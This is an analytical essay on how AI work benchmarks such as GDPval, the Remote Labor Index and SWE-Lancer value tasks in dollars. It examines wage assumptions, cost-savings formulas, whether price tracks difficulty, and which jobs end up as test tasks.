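*AlphaEval* also prices the same hours at Beijing wages, which gives a total of ¥391,000 to ¥570,000, or about $57,000 to $83,000 at the exchange rate Zhou and colleagues used. The total at American wages is about 2.7 times as high.

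The gap varies by field. *AlphaEval*'s software tasks are worth about 3.5 times as much at US wages as at Beijing wages, while its finance tasks are worth only twice as much. This makes software the most valuable field at US wages and finance the most valuable at Beijing wages. An AI system that is better at finance than at software would therefore earn a larger share of the total at Beijing wages than at US wages for the same work.

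$OneMillion-Bench has an even wider gap. In the three fields where the Global and Chinese sets have the same average hours, the Global rate is about five times the Chinese rate in natural science and industry, and 13 times in healthcare. Healthcare makes up 32% of the Global set's value and 19% of the Chinese set's, while finance makes up 18% of the Global set's value and 32% of the Chinese set's.

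### Implied hourly rates

The table gives the implied hourly rate for each task set, with yuan converted to dollars at the same exchange rate.

| Task set | Average value | Average hours | Implied hourly rate | Whose pay it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | $6.86 | 2.3 | $3 | Junior office workers in China |
| Remote Labor Index | $632.60 | 28.9 | $22 | Freelancers, mostly on Upwork |
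| $OneMillion-Bench, Chinese set | $673 | 23.9 | $28 | Professionals in China's largest cities |
| GDPval, full set | $391 | 8.6 | $45 | US employees on the median wage for their occupation |
| GDPval, gold subset | $361 | 6.7 | $54 | US employees on the median wage for their occupation |
| *AlphaEval* at US wages | $1,638–2,457 | 25.7 | $64–95 | US employees in the middle half of their occupation's pay range, with benefits |
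| $OneMillion-Bench, Global set | $5,042 | 25.5 | $198 | Senior professionals at US rates, with benefits |

The highest rate is about 67 times the lowest, but the two rates are for different work. OmegaUse-OfficeVal consists of jobs that a company might give an intern, such as tidying up a presentation. The Global set includes medical questions that Yang and colleagues value at $355 an hour. Within that set, the rate for healthcare is four times the rate for natural science. *AlphaEval*'s comparison between the United States and Beijing is much better evidence about the effect of wages, because the tasks and hours are identical.

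Long tasks also count for more in these rates. Suppose a set has a one-hour task at $25 an hour and a nine-hour task at $75 an hour. The average of the two wages is $50, but the set is worth $700 and takes 10 hours, so its implied hourly rate is $70.

This may explain why GDPval's gold subset has more than one implied rate. Patwardhan and colleagues give two sets of averages for it, which imply $54 and $42 an hour even though both use median wages for the same occupations. The experts behind the $42 figure probably gave relatively more hours to tasks in lower-paid occupations. The researchers' estimate for reviewing AI work, $86 for 109 minutes, implies $47 an hour.

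### What GDPval's experts would cost

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the median wage probably understates what GDPval's experts, who average 14 years of experience, would cost. They recruited these experts partly for their record of promotion and management responsibility, so many presumably earned well above the median.

The wages and the hours may also describe different people. If experts report how long they would take themselves, the hours are a fast worker's but the wage is an average worker's. For example, an expert might finish a report in 4 hours at $80 an hour, or $320 in total. A typical employee might take 7 hours at $45 an hour, or $315. Multiplying the expert's 4 hours by the typical employee's $45 gives $180, which is too little to hire either of them.

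Knowing what OpenAI paid the experts would help show how far the median falls short. Patwardhan and colleagues say only that they paid well. Brand and Burnham could not find out how much, and they also found no pay figure for APEX-Agents, an evaluation with tasks by bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Freelancers received $41 for each project they sold to the Remote Labor Index, but that figure doesn't help because the payment was for old files.

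The best available evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, analysed its records for more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15–25% more per hour at micro1 than in their main jobs. Those in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarce credentials earned 35–50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. The premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjustment for field, credentials and experience.

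These premiums come from a single platform and depend on what the professionals said their main jobs paid. They may also overstate what evaluators generally have to offer, since people who could earn more elsewhere would have turned the work down and would be missing from the data. Esposito and Zhang don't give hourly rates in dollars, but their percentages allow a rough calculation for GDPval. If its experts normally earn 1.5 times the median wage and want 20% more for evaluation work, they cost 1.8 times the median, and the average task in the gold subset would be worth about $650 instead of $361.

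### How GDPval estimates savings

An error of that size seems likely to distort an estimate of how much money AI saves, but whether it does depends on how the estimate accounts for the people who check the AI's work.

Patwardhan and colleagues begin with a "naive" ratio, the cost of the human's work divided by the cost of running the model. In 2025, an average task cost about $0.76 with GPT-5 and $361 with the human, a ratio of 474. This ratio leaves out the cost of checking GPT-5's work and counts all of it as usable, although GPT-5's win rate against the experts was only 39%.

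Their "try once, then fix it" estimate is more realistic. GPT-5 attempts the task, and a professional reviews the result. If it isn't good enough, the professional does the whole task by hand. Writing H for the cost of the human's work, M for the cost of running the model, R for the cost of the review and p for the model's win rate, the savings ratio is

H / (M + R + (1 − p) × H).

For GPT-5, the expected cost is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. Dividing $361 by $307 gives 1.18. The company saves $54 a task, or 15%, far less than the naive ratio implies.

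Now suppose that every wage is twice as high, because GDPval's experts really cost twice the median.

| | GDPval's wages | Doubled wages |
|---|---|---|
| Human's work (H) | $361 | $722 |
| Review (R) | $86 | $172 |
| Running GPT-5 (M) | $0.76 | $0.76 |
| Expected cost when GPT-5 tries first | $307 | $613 |
| Naive ratio | 474 | 948 |
| "Try once, then fix it" ratio | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Savings per task | $54 | $109 |

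The naive ratio doubles, but the more realistic one rises only from 1.176 to 1.177. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by H shows why:

1 / (M/H + R/H + 1 − p).

Doubling wages doubles both R and H, so R/H stays at 0.24. Only M/H changes, and it was already tiny. Even if wages rose without limit, the ratio would never exceed 1.18.

Companies can therefore make a claim based on the naive ratio sound more impressive by choosing a more expensive professional for the comparison. A claim that includes review and rework is much harder to inflate this way. Measuring time instead of cost gives almost the same result and requires no wages. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that letting GPT-5 try first makes the work 1.12 times faster.

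### What changes the savings

By the same formula, letting a model try first saves money only if its win rate is higher than (M + R) / H, which is about 24% for GPT-5's costs. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was 5,172 times cheaper than the human by the naive ratio, but its win rate was only 12.5%. With review and rework included, using it cost more than having the professional do everything, and the savings ratio was 0.90.

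A better model raises the ratio much more than a higher wage does. Brand and Burnham report that the best GDPval score had reached 74% by February 2026, counting ties. If review took as long as before and running the model still cost very little, a 74% win rate would give a ratio of about 2. Even a model that succeeded every time would raise the ratio to only about 4.2, because a professional would still spend 109 minutes checking each result.

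The savings ratio also depends on the standard for acceptable work. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human's, and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a company redid only that 29%, it would redo about 18% of all tasks instead of 61%, and the savings ratio would rise from 1.18 to about 2.4.

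Wages affect the ratio when the reviewer and the worker earn different amounts. If a typical employee would do the task for $361 but a senior colleague who earns twice as much has to review GPT-5's version, the ratio falls to 0.92 and the company loses money. If the senior colleague would normally do the task and a typical employee can review it, the ratio rises to 1.37. A claim about savings should therefore state both wages, especially in fields such as law and medicine, where an experienced professional may have to approve the work.

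The wage level also matters when the model is expensive to run compared with paying a person. In OmegaUse-OfficeVal, the models cost between $0.22 and $1.76 a task and a human costs $6.86, so the naive ratio is between 4 and 32. The best-scoring model, GLM-5.2, costs $1.48. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how long it takes to review the models' work, so this illustration borrows GDPval's review share of 24% and GPT-5's win rate of 39%. With these figures, letting GLM-5.2 try first gives a savings ratio of 0.94, which means the office loses money. Doubling the wage raises the ratio to 1.05, and the office saves money.

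This case may become more common as AI systems spend longer on each task. GPT-5's $0.76 was negligible next to any professional's wage, but the Remote Labor Index now lets its most expensive agent spend up to $150 on a project, and the median project cost $200. If a run uses the full $150, whether the system saves anything could depend on whether the comparison uses a freelancer's rate or a US employee's.

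Mistakes that the reviewer misses are another cost that doesn't rise with the wage. Patwardhan and colleagues leave them out of the formula, although about 3% of the ratings for the tasks GPT-5 lost were "catastrophic", for example because the work insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. A single $10,000 mistake cancels the savings on about 185 tasks at GDPval's wages, or about 92 at double those wages. The formula also leaves out the cost of checking human work, which can contain serious mistakes too.

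## Whether a higher price means a harder task

A total measured in dollars gives expensive tasks more weight than cheap ones. If the expensive tasks were also the difficult ones, a high total would mean an AI system can handle difficult work. Expensify, whose freelance jobs make up SWE-Lancer, describes its prices as rising with difficulty, from $250 for simple bug fixes to $32,000 for complex features.

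The argument for using price as a guide to difficulty has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Harder work takes longer or needs skills that fewer people have.
2. Workers ask for more money to do such work.
3. Clients pay what the workers ask.
4. A task with a higher price is therefore a harder task.

The premises are often true, but they only explain why a hard task would be expensive. An evaluator can't infer difficulty from price alone, because several other things also make tasks expensive.

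Work can take a long time because there is a lot of it. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects in the Remote Labor Index and concluded that multimedia work is slow mainly because it involves so many fiddly details. A 3D model of some earbuds with five short animations took 60 hours. A set of interior designs for an apartment took 22 hours but was the most expensive of the ten projects. Neither the hours nor the prices show which project a freelancer would be more likely to fail at.

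Workers also charge more for urgent or tedious jobs. Under an earlier version of Expensify's rules for contributors, a developer earned a 50% bonus if the company accepted the finished code within three business days, and lost 50% if acceptance took more than six. The same $1,000 fix could pay $1,500 or $500. Expensify later dropped both adjustments. As for tedious work, *Bounties in Open Source Development on GitHub* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that some software problems are too cumbersome and unexciting for volunteers. Prices also depend on where workers live. The same *AlphaEval* tasks cost about 2.7 times as much at US wages as at Beijing wages.

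Clients can pay more for harder work only if they know which work is harder, and they often set a price before anyone has diagnosed the problem. Open Collective, a platform that helps groups manage shared funds, offered set rewards for fixing problems in its software. It paid $300 for medium complexity and $1,000 for the top level, but $100 for problems of "simple or unknown complexity", so a $100 reward could mean that the fix was easy or that nobody had looked into the problem yet.

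A high price can also go with a very short fix. In a 2022 Expensify issue, reproduced in Lightrun's *Request/Send money available in default-rooms/chatrooms with 2 members, error if used*, the app showed payment buttons in chat rooms where they didn't work. The listed price was $1,000, and one commenter's solution was to add a single check to the code. But a short fix doesn't prove that the task was easy. The same commenter noted that the first developer to find the right place in the code might not have realised that the change would affect the bill-splitting feature.

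### Hours, rate and everything else

A price can be split into three factors:

P = h × w × m.

h is the number of hours, w is the usual hourly rate for that kind of work where the worker lives, and m is a multiplier for everything else, such as urgency, bargaining, the worker's reputation or a client's poor guess. For the checkout repair, the developer's usual rate was $40, so the price was 4 × $40 × 1.25 = $200.

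A hard job can raise all three factors by taking more hours, requiring an expensive specialist and leading a cautious freelancer to charge extra for the risk of failure. But each factor can also be high for other reasons, as these invented jobs for the same shop show.

| Job | Hours | Usual rate | Remainder | Price | Freelancers who would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the checkout page | 4 | $40 | 1.25 | $200 | 25% |
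| Copy product descriptions | 20 | $10 | 1 | $200 | 1% |
| Recover damaged order records | 2 | $100 | 1 | $200 | 50% |
| Change a banner late at night | 1 | $40 | 5 | $200 | 2% |

An AI system that completed any of these jobs would earn the same $200.

### What the correlation with hours shows

The Remote Labor Index has both a price and a number of hours for about 200 of its projects. Mazeika and colleagues compared the logarithms of the two and found a correlation of 0.785. Logarithms suit this comparison because they turn the factors of a price into a sum:

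log P = log h + log w + log m.

Squaring the correlation gives 0.62, so differences in hours account for about 62% of the variation in log prices. The other 38% comes from differences in rates, from the remainder and from reporting errors.

That 38% leaves room for large differences in price between projects of the same length. Mazeika and colleagues describe the prices as roughly log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For such a curve, the mean price of $632.60 and the median of $200 are enough to estimate the spread:

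σ² = 2 × ln(632.60 / 200) ≈ 2.3, so σ ≈ 1.5.

The spread in price that hours don't explain is about 1.5 × √0.38 ≈ 0.94 on a natural-log scale, or a factor of about 2.6 in either direction. By this rough calculation, a third of the projects that took the median 11.5 hours would cost less than $80 or more than $510.

The true correlation between price and hours may be lower than 0.785, because the same professional usually reported both figures. Someone who remembers earning $500 but has forgotten the hours might divide by $25 an hour and report 20 hours. Some of the prices are also "fair price" estimates, which a professional may have made by multiplying hours by a rate. Either calculation would raise the correlation. If everyone used $25 an hour, it would be 1, even if they had remembered every project's hours wrongly.

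Some errors, such as rounding and random slips of memory, tend to weaken a correlation rather than inflate it, so nobody can say exactly how far off the figure is. The figure also covers projects of hugely different sizes, and price separates a two-hour job from a 200-hour one much more reliably than a 10-hour job from a 15-hour one.

Mazeika and colleagues present costs and completion times as evidence that the Index covers a broad range of difficulty. But even a perfect correlation between the two would show only that price is a good measure of hours, not of difficulty per hour. Difficulty per hour is much higher for the checkout repair than for four hours of copying product descriptions.

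### Bounties that rise

Bounties provide a better argument that price reveals difficulty. A bounty is a reward for whoever fixes a particular software issue, and it usually pays nothing for a failed attempt. A developer therefore has to consider the chance of success. If p is the chance of being paid, the lowest bounty, b, worth accepting is

b = h × w / p.

A developer who wants $40 an hour for four hours of work needs a bounty of at least $200 if they are 80% sure of success, and at least $400 if they are only 40% sure. A sponsor who doesn't know how hard the problem is can start low and raise the bounty until somebody accepts, so the final price should be higher for harder problems. An hourly rate doesn't have to cover the risk of failure in this way, because the client also pays for the hours that lead nowhere.

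The weakness of this argument is that p is the chance of being paid, which depends on more than the chance of solving the problem. According to Expensify's contributor guide, a developer has to reproduce the fault, find its cause and propose a solution before the company hires anyone for the job. Under the company's rules, time spent on a proposal doesn't guarantee payment. Suppose five equally good developers each spend 2 hours on proposals for a $250 fix that takes 4 more hours to write. Each wins one job in five, so a developer spends 10 hours on proposals for every 4 hours of coding and earns about $18 an hour, compared with about $42 for someone who faces no competition. Competition for an easy fix can therefore raise the price a developer needs, just as a real risk of failure can.

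Expensify's payments could also change for reasons unrelated to the original problem. The amount depended on how quickly the company accepted the code and on whether the code caused a regression, meaning a new fault in something that used to work. Each regression cut the payment by 50%. Expensify later dropped the speed adjustments but kept the regression penalty. The penalty is somewhat related to difficulty, because code that easily breaks other features is hard to change safely, but it lowers the payout for such work.

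Suppose a sponsor offers $100 for a fix, doubles the offer every week and finds a developer at $800. The problem may have been hard, but there are other explanations, and the price alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

| Why nobody accepted less | What the issue's history would show |
|---|---|
| The problem was hard | Several capable developers tried and failed |
| Nobody noticed it | There were few visitors, and the first serious attempt succeeded |
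| The description was poor | Developers could not reproduce the fault until the sponsor added details |
| The first offers were too low | The fix took 16 hours of routine work, worth $640 at $40 an hour |

The doubling also makes the final price imprecise. The developer who took the job at $800 might have accepted $410, but the sponsor never offered that amount.

Some real bounties are for neglected or poorly paid work. Mautic, an open-source marketing program with a very small core team, offers bounties for "neglected but important issues". A commenter on the software site Launchpad, discussing a bounty that had reached $400, thought $4,000 would let someone with the right skills spend a month on the problem between jobs. Over a 160-hour month, $4,000 is $25 an hour and $400 is $2.50, which is far too low even for routine work. The commenter also complained that the site hosting the bounty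 was unpopular and that suitable developers might never see the offer. If the sponsor had raised the bounty to $4,000 and found someone, the increase would have corrected a low price and perhaps attracted attention, but it would not have shown that the work was especially likely to fail.

### What happened to 5,445 bounties

Zhou, Wang and colleagues studied 5,445 bounties, worth $406,425 in total, from Bountysource, a platform where anyone could offer money for a fix to open-source software. The bounties covered 3,509 issues reported between 2012 and 2017 in 1,203 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Several people could contribute to the same reward, and 795 issues had more than one bounty.

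Developers had fixed the problem and collected the money for about 43% of the issues. The correlation between the size of the reward and whether someone collected it was only 0.14. This does not settle whether price tracks difficulty, because two effects could largely cancel out. More money attracts more developers, but people may also offer more money for harder problems. The researchers recorded whether anyone eventually collected the reward, but not how many people tried and failed.

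In the 768 projects that had used a bounty only once, reward size was the best predictor of success, and successful bounties were typically 2.5 times as large as failed ones. In projects that used bounties often, the difference was usually not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the less active projects needed larger rewards to attract attention, and that inexperienced sponsors sometimes offered more than a fix was worth, which developers then accepted as easy money. In both explanations, a large reward helps get an issue solved but is weak evidence that the issue was hard.

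Timing mattered more than price overall. The chance of success was 53.2% when the first bounty appeared one to six months after the issue was reported, compared with 30.1% when it appeared later. Older issues might be harder, and the ones developers solved took longer, but some were obsolete. One sponsor offered $5 for a new feature in an Ubuntu Phone app almost a year after it was requested, and the project closed the issue because people had stopped using the phone system. If the sponsor had kept raising that bounty, the task would have had a high price even though nobody needed the work.

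Sometimes price played no part. Developers fixed 479 of the issues without collecting the reward. Only 19 of these cases included an explanation. In seven of those 19, the developer said money was not the motive. In nine others, several people had worked on the fix and felt that no single person should claim the bounty, which the platform could not divide.

The presence of a bounty may be more informative than its size. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier study of 31 projects in which developers closed issues with bounties less often, and more slowly, than issues without them. People may offer money mainly when an issue is already stuck, either because it is hard or because nobody wants to do it.

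Price mattered more on Gitcoin, a platform where the owner of an issue sets a reward in cryptocurrency. *Studying the association between Gitcoin's issues and resolving outcomes* (Choetkiertikul, Puengmongkolchaikit and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 4,000 issues and found that the value of the bounty was among the factors most strongly associated with the outcome. The length of the project, the description and the type of issue were also important. The contrast with Bountysource suggests that the link between price and success depends partly on how a platform works, so applying a rule from either one to Expensify's jobs on Upwork would be risky.

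### Predicting prices on TopCoder

TopCoder runs contests in which developers compete for a prize by building software to a client's requirements. In *Pricing crowdsourcing-based software development tasks* (2013), Mao, Yang and colleagues tried to predict the prizes from information about the tasks. They used 5,910 tasks to identify 16 factors that might affect the price, then tested 12 prediction models on the 490 completed projects for which they had full details. The models could predict the price to within 30% for more than 80% of the projects.

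Prices on TopCoder therefore follow a pattern, but the pattern need not reflect difficulty. Suppose an organiser always pays $500 for a design task and $1,000 for a programming task. A model that learned this rule would predict every price, even if developers failed at design twice as often. Lotfalian Saremi, Saremi and Martinez-Mejorado (2020), in *How Much Should I Pay?*, report that experts commonly price such tasks and that checking the prices for consistency across tasks is a constant problem. Their best model sorted tasks into the right price group 90% of the time. Such accuracy shows that a model has learned how experts set prices, including any mistakes they regularly make.

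*Software crowdsourcing task pricing based on topic model analysis* used the written requirements of 2,016 TopCoder tasks to suggest prices early in planning. That could help a client choose a prize similar to those for past tasks. A researcher who wanted to know whether expensive tasks are harder would have to compare prices with failure rates among developers who seriously attempted the tasks. The 490 projects that Mao and colleagues used for testing are a poor sample for this because they were all completed, and the hardest tasks are the least likely to be completed.

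### Difficulty for people and for AI systems

Even if prices ranked tasks perfectly by how often people fail at them, that ranking might be a poor one for an AI system. Rare skills are expensive because few people have them, but an AI model may have learned the same skills from its training data and be able to use them for a few cents. The model may also fail at things that most people find easy, such as noticing that a chair changes shape between two pictures of the same room.

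An evaluator also can't predict from hourly rates alone which set of tasks will be harder for AI systems. GDPval's gold subset implies a much higher rate than the Remote Labor Index, but in February 2026 the best AI systems scored far better on GDPval. On APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from highly paid professions, Brand and Burnham put the best score at 30%, between the best scores on the other two, although its developers had revised the tasks to make them harder for AI. The comparison doesn't show that well-paid work is easier for AI, because these evaluations also differ in task length, file types and grading.

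The first systems tested on the Remote Labor Index performed very differently on different kinds of work. They did best with sound, images and text but often failed when they had to inspect something visual or interactive and correct it, as in architecture and game development. They produced floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches and games that worked but looked unprofessional.

No one appears to have published AI success rates by price band for either the Remote Labor Index or SWE-Lancer. The nearest substitute is the average price of the projects each system completed on the Index at launch, which can be calculated from Mazeika and colleagues' totals.

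| System | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | $256 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | $172 |

All four averages are far below the Index's mean of $632.60. A few very expensive projects raise that mean, so five or six projects picked at random would often average much less too. With so few successes, the figures are compatible with both a strong effect of price on the systems' success and no effect at all.

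For SWE-Lancer, Expensify reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best system at launch, earned $403,000 of a possible $1 million. A system could reach that sum by solving about 40% of the tasks at every price, or by solving most of the cheap ones and a few expensive features. Revelo, which offers a similar set of 20 freelance jobs, separates price from difficulty by taking each job's price from the closing price of the original listing and basing its difficulty level on how often AI systems pass it.

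Anyone who runs the public version of SWE-Lancer could do the missing analysis, because Inspect Evals includes a price for every task. The 195 engineering tasks would make four price bands of about 49 tasks each. At a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error for one band would be about 14 percentage points, so the test would detect a large effect of price but not a small one. The managerial tasks would need a separate analysis, since a system can pass some of them by guessing. If the pass rate fell as prices rose, the cause could be that expensive tasks are longer. To check this, someone would have to time or estimate the work, since the dataset doesn't list hours, and then compare cheap and expensive tasks that take a person about the same time.

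## Which jobs are posted and which become test tasks

Even a clear result from SWE-Lancer's price bands would apply only to jobs that one company advertised, paid for and made public. Work passes through several filters before it becomes a test task, and each filter changes the mix of jobs. The tasks therefore differ systematically from the work they represent, and the resulting distortion is called a selection effect.

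The shop with the broken checkout page had plenty of other work that month. The table shows some of the jobs an evaluator would never see.

| Filter | What drops out |
|---|---|
| Work the shop would give to an outsider | Choosing next season's products, placating a supplier |
| Jobs the owner posts online | The bookkeeping, which goes to an accountant down the road |
| Jobs that someone completes | A loyalty app that two freelancers gave up on |
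| Jobs an evaluator can obtain | Tidying a customer list full of private addresses |
| Jobs an evaluator can grade | Improving the shop's position in search results, which takes months to show an effect |

The checkout repair passes all of these filters. Keeping only completed jobs also makes people look more reliable than they are. One in four comparable freelancers would have failed at the repair, but the records contain only the developer who succeeded. A reader who sees that an AI system passed 41% of such tasks may wrongly compare that with a human success rate of 100%.

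### What a firm gives to outsiders

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies employ people when they could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that buying has its own costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing on a price and writing a contract. Oliver Williamson later studied when these transaction costs are high, as they are for work that nobody can fully describe in advance. They are also high for work that requires knowledge of a single customer's business, because that knowledge is worth little elsewhere and the customer can't easily replace a supplier who has it.

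Let P be the outsider's price, T the transaction costs and C the cost of doing the work inside the firm. The firm saves money by outsourcing when

P + T < C.

For the checkout repair, P is $200. Suppose the owner spends $50 of time writing the post, choosing a freelancer and testing the result. An employee would need $400 of time to learn the payment software and fix the fault, so outsourcing costs $250 and saves $150. Choosing next season's products might also take $400 of an employee's time, and a consultant might offer to do it for $200. But the owner would have to explain the shop's customers, suppliers and finances and judge the advice. If that takes $300 of time, outsourcing costs $500, so the owner keeps the work in the shop.

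Work posted as freelance jobs tends to be easy to specify, to separate from the rest of the business and to check, because transaction costs are lowest for such work. Evaluators look for the same properties when they choose test tasks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 tests of AI agents with US employment and concluded that the tests favour areas with clear instructions and easily checked results. AI systems probably do better on such work than on other paid work, so the selection of both posted jobs and test tasks tends to raise scores.

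Some outsourced work is difficult. Williamson also considered how often a firm needs a kind of work. A company that wants one 3D animation a year has no reason to employ an animator, however skilled the work is. Freelance marketplaces therefore have a lot of specialist design work, which has been difficult for AI systems.

### Jobs that clients no longer post

AI is also changing which jobs reach the marketplace. A client who can translate a document with a chatbot doesn't need to post the job. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, says that Upwork's managers acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. It also cites data from the analytics firm Vollna showing that writing projects fell by 32% and translation projects by 20%. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1%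 for the whole market. The market-wide fall suggests that AI may not be the only cause.

Earlier research found smaller changes in the same direction. Brookings reported that freelancers in occupations more exposed to generative AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after the new tools appeared in 2022. According to The Decoder, after ChatGPT's launch, posts for automatable work required slightly more skills and had 5.71% higher budgets. Clients may have done the simplest jobs themselves and posted the harder ones.

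If an evaluation regularly adds new jobs, an AI system's score can fall because clients stop posting the jobs it can do. Suppose clients post 100 jobs and the system can do 40 of them. Clients then start using the system and stop posting 30 of those 40. The system can do only 10 of the remaining 70 jobs, so its score falls from 40% to 14% although it works as well as before. A fixed set of jobs avoids this problem but gradually stops reflecting what clients currently buy.

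### How the Remote Labor Index chose its projects

The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It has no projects from accounting and bookkeeping, network administration or lead generation (finding potential customers), though Mazeika and colleagues did not list any of these as exclusions.

The researchers had practical reasons for most of the exclusions, which affect the score in different directions. In the table, "higher" means that leaving the work out probably makes the score higher than it would be for all remote freelance work. These are judgements, since nobody has tested AI systems on the missing projects.

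| Excluded work | Effect on the score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Team projects | Higher | AI agents are weak at coordinating with others |
| Open-ended, long-term roles | Higher | The worker has to decide what needs doing as circumstances change |
| Work with clients, such as tutoring | Probably higher | The worker has to respond to a person, though AI can handle some routine support |
| Work on a client's live systems, such as testing a website | Probably higher | The worker has to operate unfamiliar software and notice faults |
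| Results that take time to judge, such as search rankings | Unclear | AI can write the pages cheaply, but they may not attract visitors |
| Collecting data from websites that forbid bots or have little traffic | Slightly lower | AI systems did well at data retrieval |
| Content writing and related categories | Lower | AI could already do many of these projects |
| Most legal categories, because of personal information | Probably lower | Much of the work consists of reading and writing text |
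| Software the grading website can't display, such as desktop programs | Probably lower | AI systems are relatively good at programming |

Mazeika and colleagues also left out physical work, such as local photography. This doesn't distort a score for remote work, but it matters if someone quotes the score as a figure for all paid work.

Writing is the only category the researchers excluded partly because of what AI could already do. They reasoned that writing projects would provide little information. That makes sense for a test meant to track progress, since a task every system passes can't be used to compare them. But the exclusion makes the score less suitable as an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. In the remaining categories, the researchers did not treat current models' success on a project as a reason to remove it.

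To see roughly how much this exclusion could matter, suppose the Index had included 30 writing projects and the best system at launch had passed half of them. It would have completed 21 of 270 projects instead of 6 of 240, raising its score from 2.5% to 7.8%. For Claude Fable 5.2, which completed about 99 of the 240 projects, passing 24 of the 30 would raise the score only from 41.3% to 45.6%. The exclusion had the largest relative effect when scores were near zero, which was also when people cited the Index as evidence that AI could do almost no freelance work.

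More work dropped out after the researchers chose the categories. They bought old work from freelancers, so confidential projects are probably scarce in the Index. They then rejected more than half of the 550 projects they bought, including those with incomplete instructions, files they couldn't display or human work that didn't satisfy the brief. Removing projects with incomplete instructions probably raised scores, since a freelancer could have asked the client for the missing details. Removing those that couldn't be displayed lowered them. Brand and Burnham consider the display requirement the reason the Index leans towards multimedia, where AI systems are weaker than with text.

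Mazeika and colleagues argue that the final set is still highly representative of remote work. They found that 275 jobs completed by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers matched the Index's projects in average length. But length is a poor guide to whether AI systems succeed on the Index. The Center for AI Safety reported in July 2026 that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer. Two sets of projects could therefore have the same average length and give very different scores.

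The researchers also compared types of work, using a language model to sort Upwork's category names into software, research and writing, and everything else. Most fell into the last group, as most of the Index's projects do. This method gives each category equal weight, however many jobs it contains. The researchers note that the jobs lean more towards software than the category names do. AI systems would probably have scored higher on a set of projects that matched the mix of jobs.

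### Upwork's own index

In November 2025 Upwork released the Human+Agent Productivity Index, which draws on the same marketplace but covers nearly the opposite kind of work. Upwork chose simple, clearly defined jobs to give AI agents a fair chance, and left out the open-ended and complex projects that make up most of its business. Of the 322 jobs in the first version, 90% had budgets between $10 and $200, while half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or more.

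According to *UpBench*, the company's paper about the dataset, every job had a fixed price and a single payment stage, and a client had paid for the result. *UpBench* excludes hourly jobs because their scope and quality are harder to determine. Freelancers with experience in each field then checked whether the job post contained enough information to do the work. For an earlier dataset, described by Terzolo, Yi and colleagues in *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, the same team used an automated "Qualification Agent" to judge whether jobs were feasible.

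Upwork also removed jobs whose price changed. Prices often change because the work turns out to be larger than expected, so this rule probably removed some difficult jobs.

The sample jobs in Upwork's index include a medical blog post, an Italian translation and a list of bank branches copied from a website. The Remote Labor Index left out content writing, and its final set has no lead generation, which dominates the sales and marketing jobs in Upwork's index. The two indexes therefore test AI on largely different freelance jobs.

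Some of Upwork's grading rules make even simple jobs hard to pass. An agent completes a job only if it meets every acceptance criterion. For the medical blog post, the client promised to supply the topic later, but the criteria require an article about obesity and specify its title. Unless the attached file named the topic, an agent could write a good article and still fail.

Simple jobs of this kind account for less than 6% of the money that passes through the platform, according to Upwork's announcement. An agent that completed 60% of them, measured by value, would have done work worth less than 3.6% of the platform's total, and the result would provide no direct evidence about the other 94%.

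Upwork earns fees when clients hire freelancers, so it benefits if clients believe that AI works best with a freelancer's help. Its main result was that expert feedback raised completion rates by up to 70%. If that is a relative increase, an agent that completed 40% of jobs alone would complete at most 68% with feedback. The agents tried again after each round of feedback, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts. VentureBeat quoted Andrew Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer, as saying that AI agents "aren't that good" on their own and that the results supported the company's belief in collaboration. Choosing easy jobs makes agents working alone look better, which runs against Upwork's commercial interest. That interest doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a good reason for someone without a stake in freelancing to repeat the comparison.

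### One company's code and the wider labour market

SWE-Lancer is much narrower than either index because all its jobs come from Expensify. Few companies publish their code and advertise individual repairs to strangers, and a company that does so has to describe each problem clearly enough for an outsider to solve it. The public code may also have been in the AI systems' training data. Clear descriptions and prior exposure to the code would both tend to raise scores compared with private software projects.

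Adding more tasks from the same company wouldn't make the result more general. Suppose an AI system's pass rate on one company's code typically differs from its average across companies by 15 percentage points. A thousand tasks from one company would measure the rate for that company accurately, but that rate would still typically be 15 points away from the average. If the tasks came from 25 randomly chosen companies, the typical error would fall to 15 / √25 = 3 points, plus a little for chance differences between tasks.

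Wang and colleagues measured how much of the US labour market AI test tasks cover. They used a language model to match the tasks to occupations and skills in O*NET, the US government database that GDPval's developers also used. Two human reviewers and the model agreed on about 90% of the matches in a sample.

| Evaluation | Job families, out of 23 | Skills, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks | 11 | 24 |
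| Remote Labor Index, nine public projects | 5 | 7 |
| SWE-Lancer, public engineering tasks | 2 | 5 |
| All 43 evaluations together | 13 | 35 |

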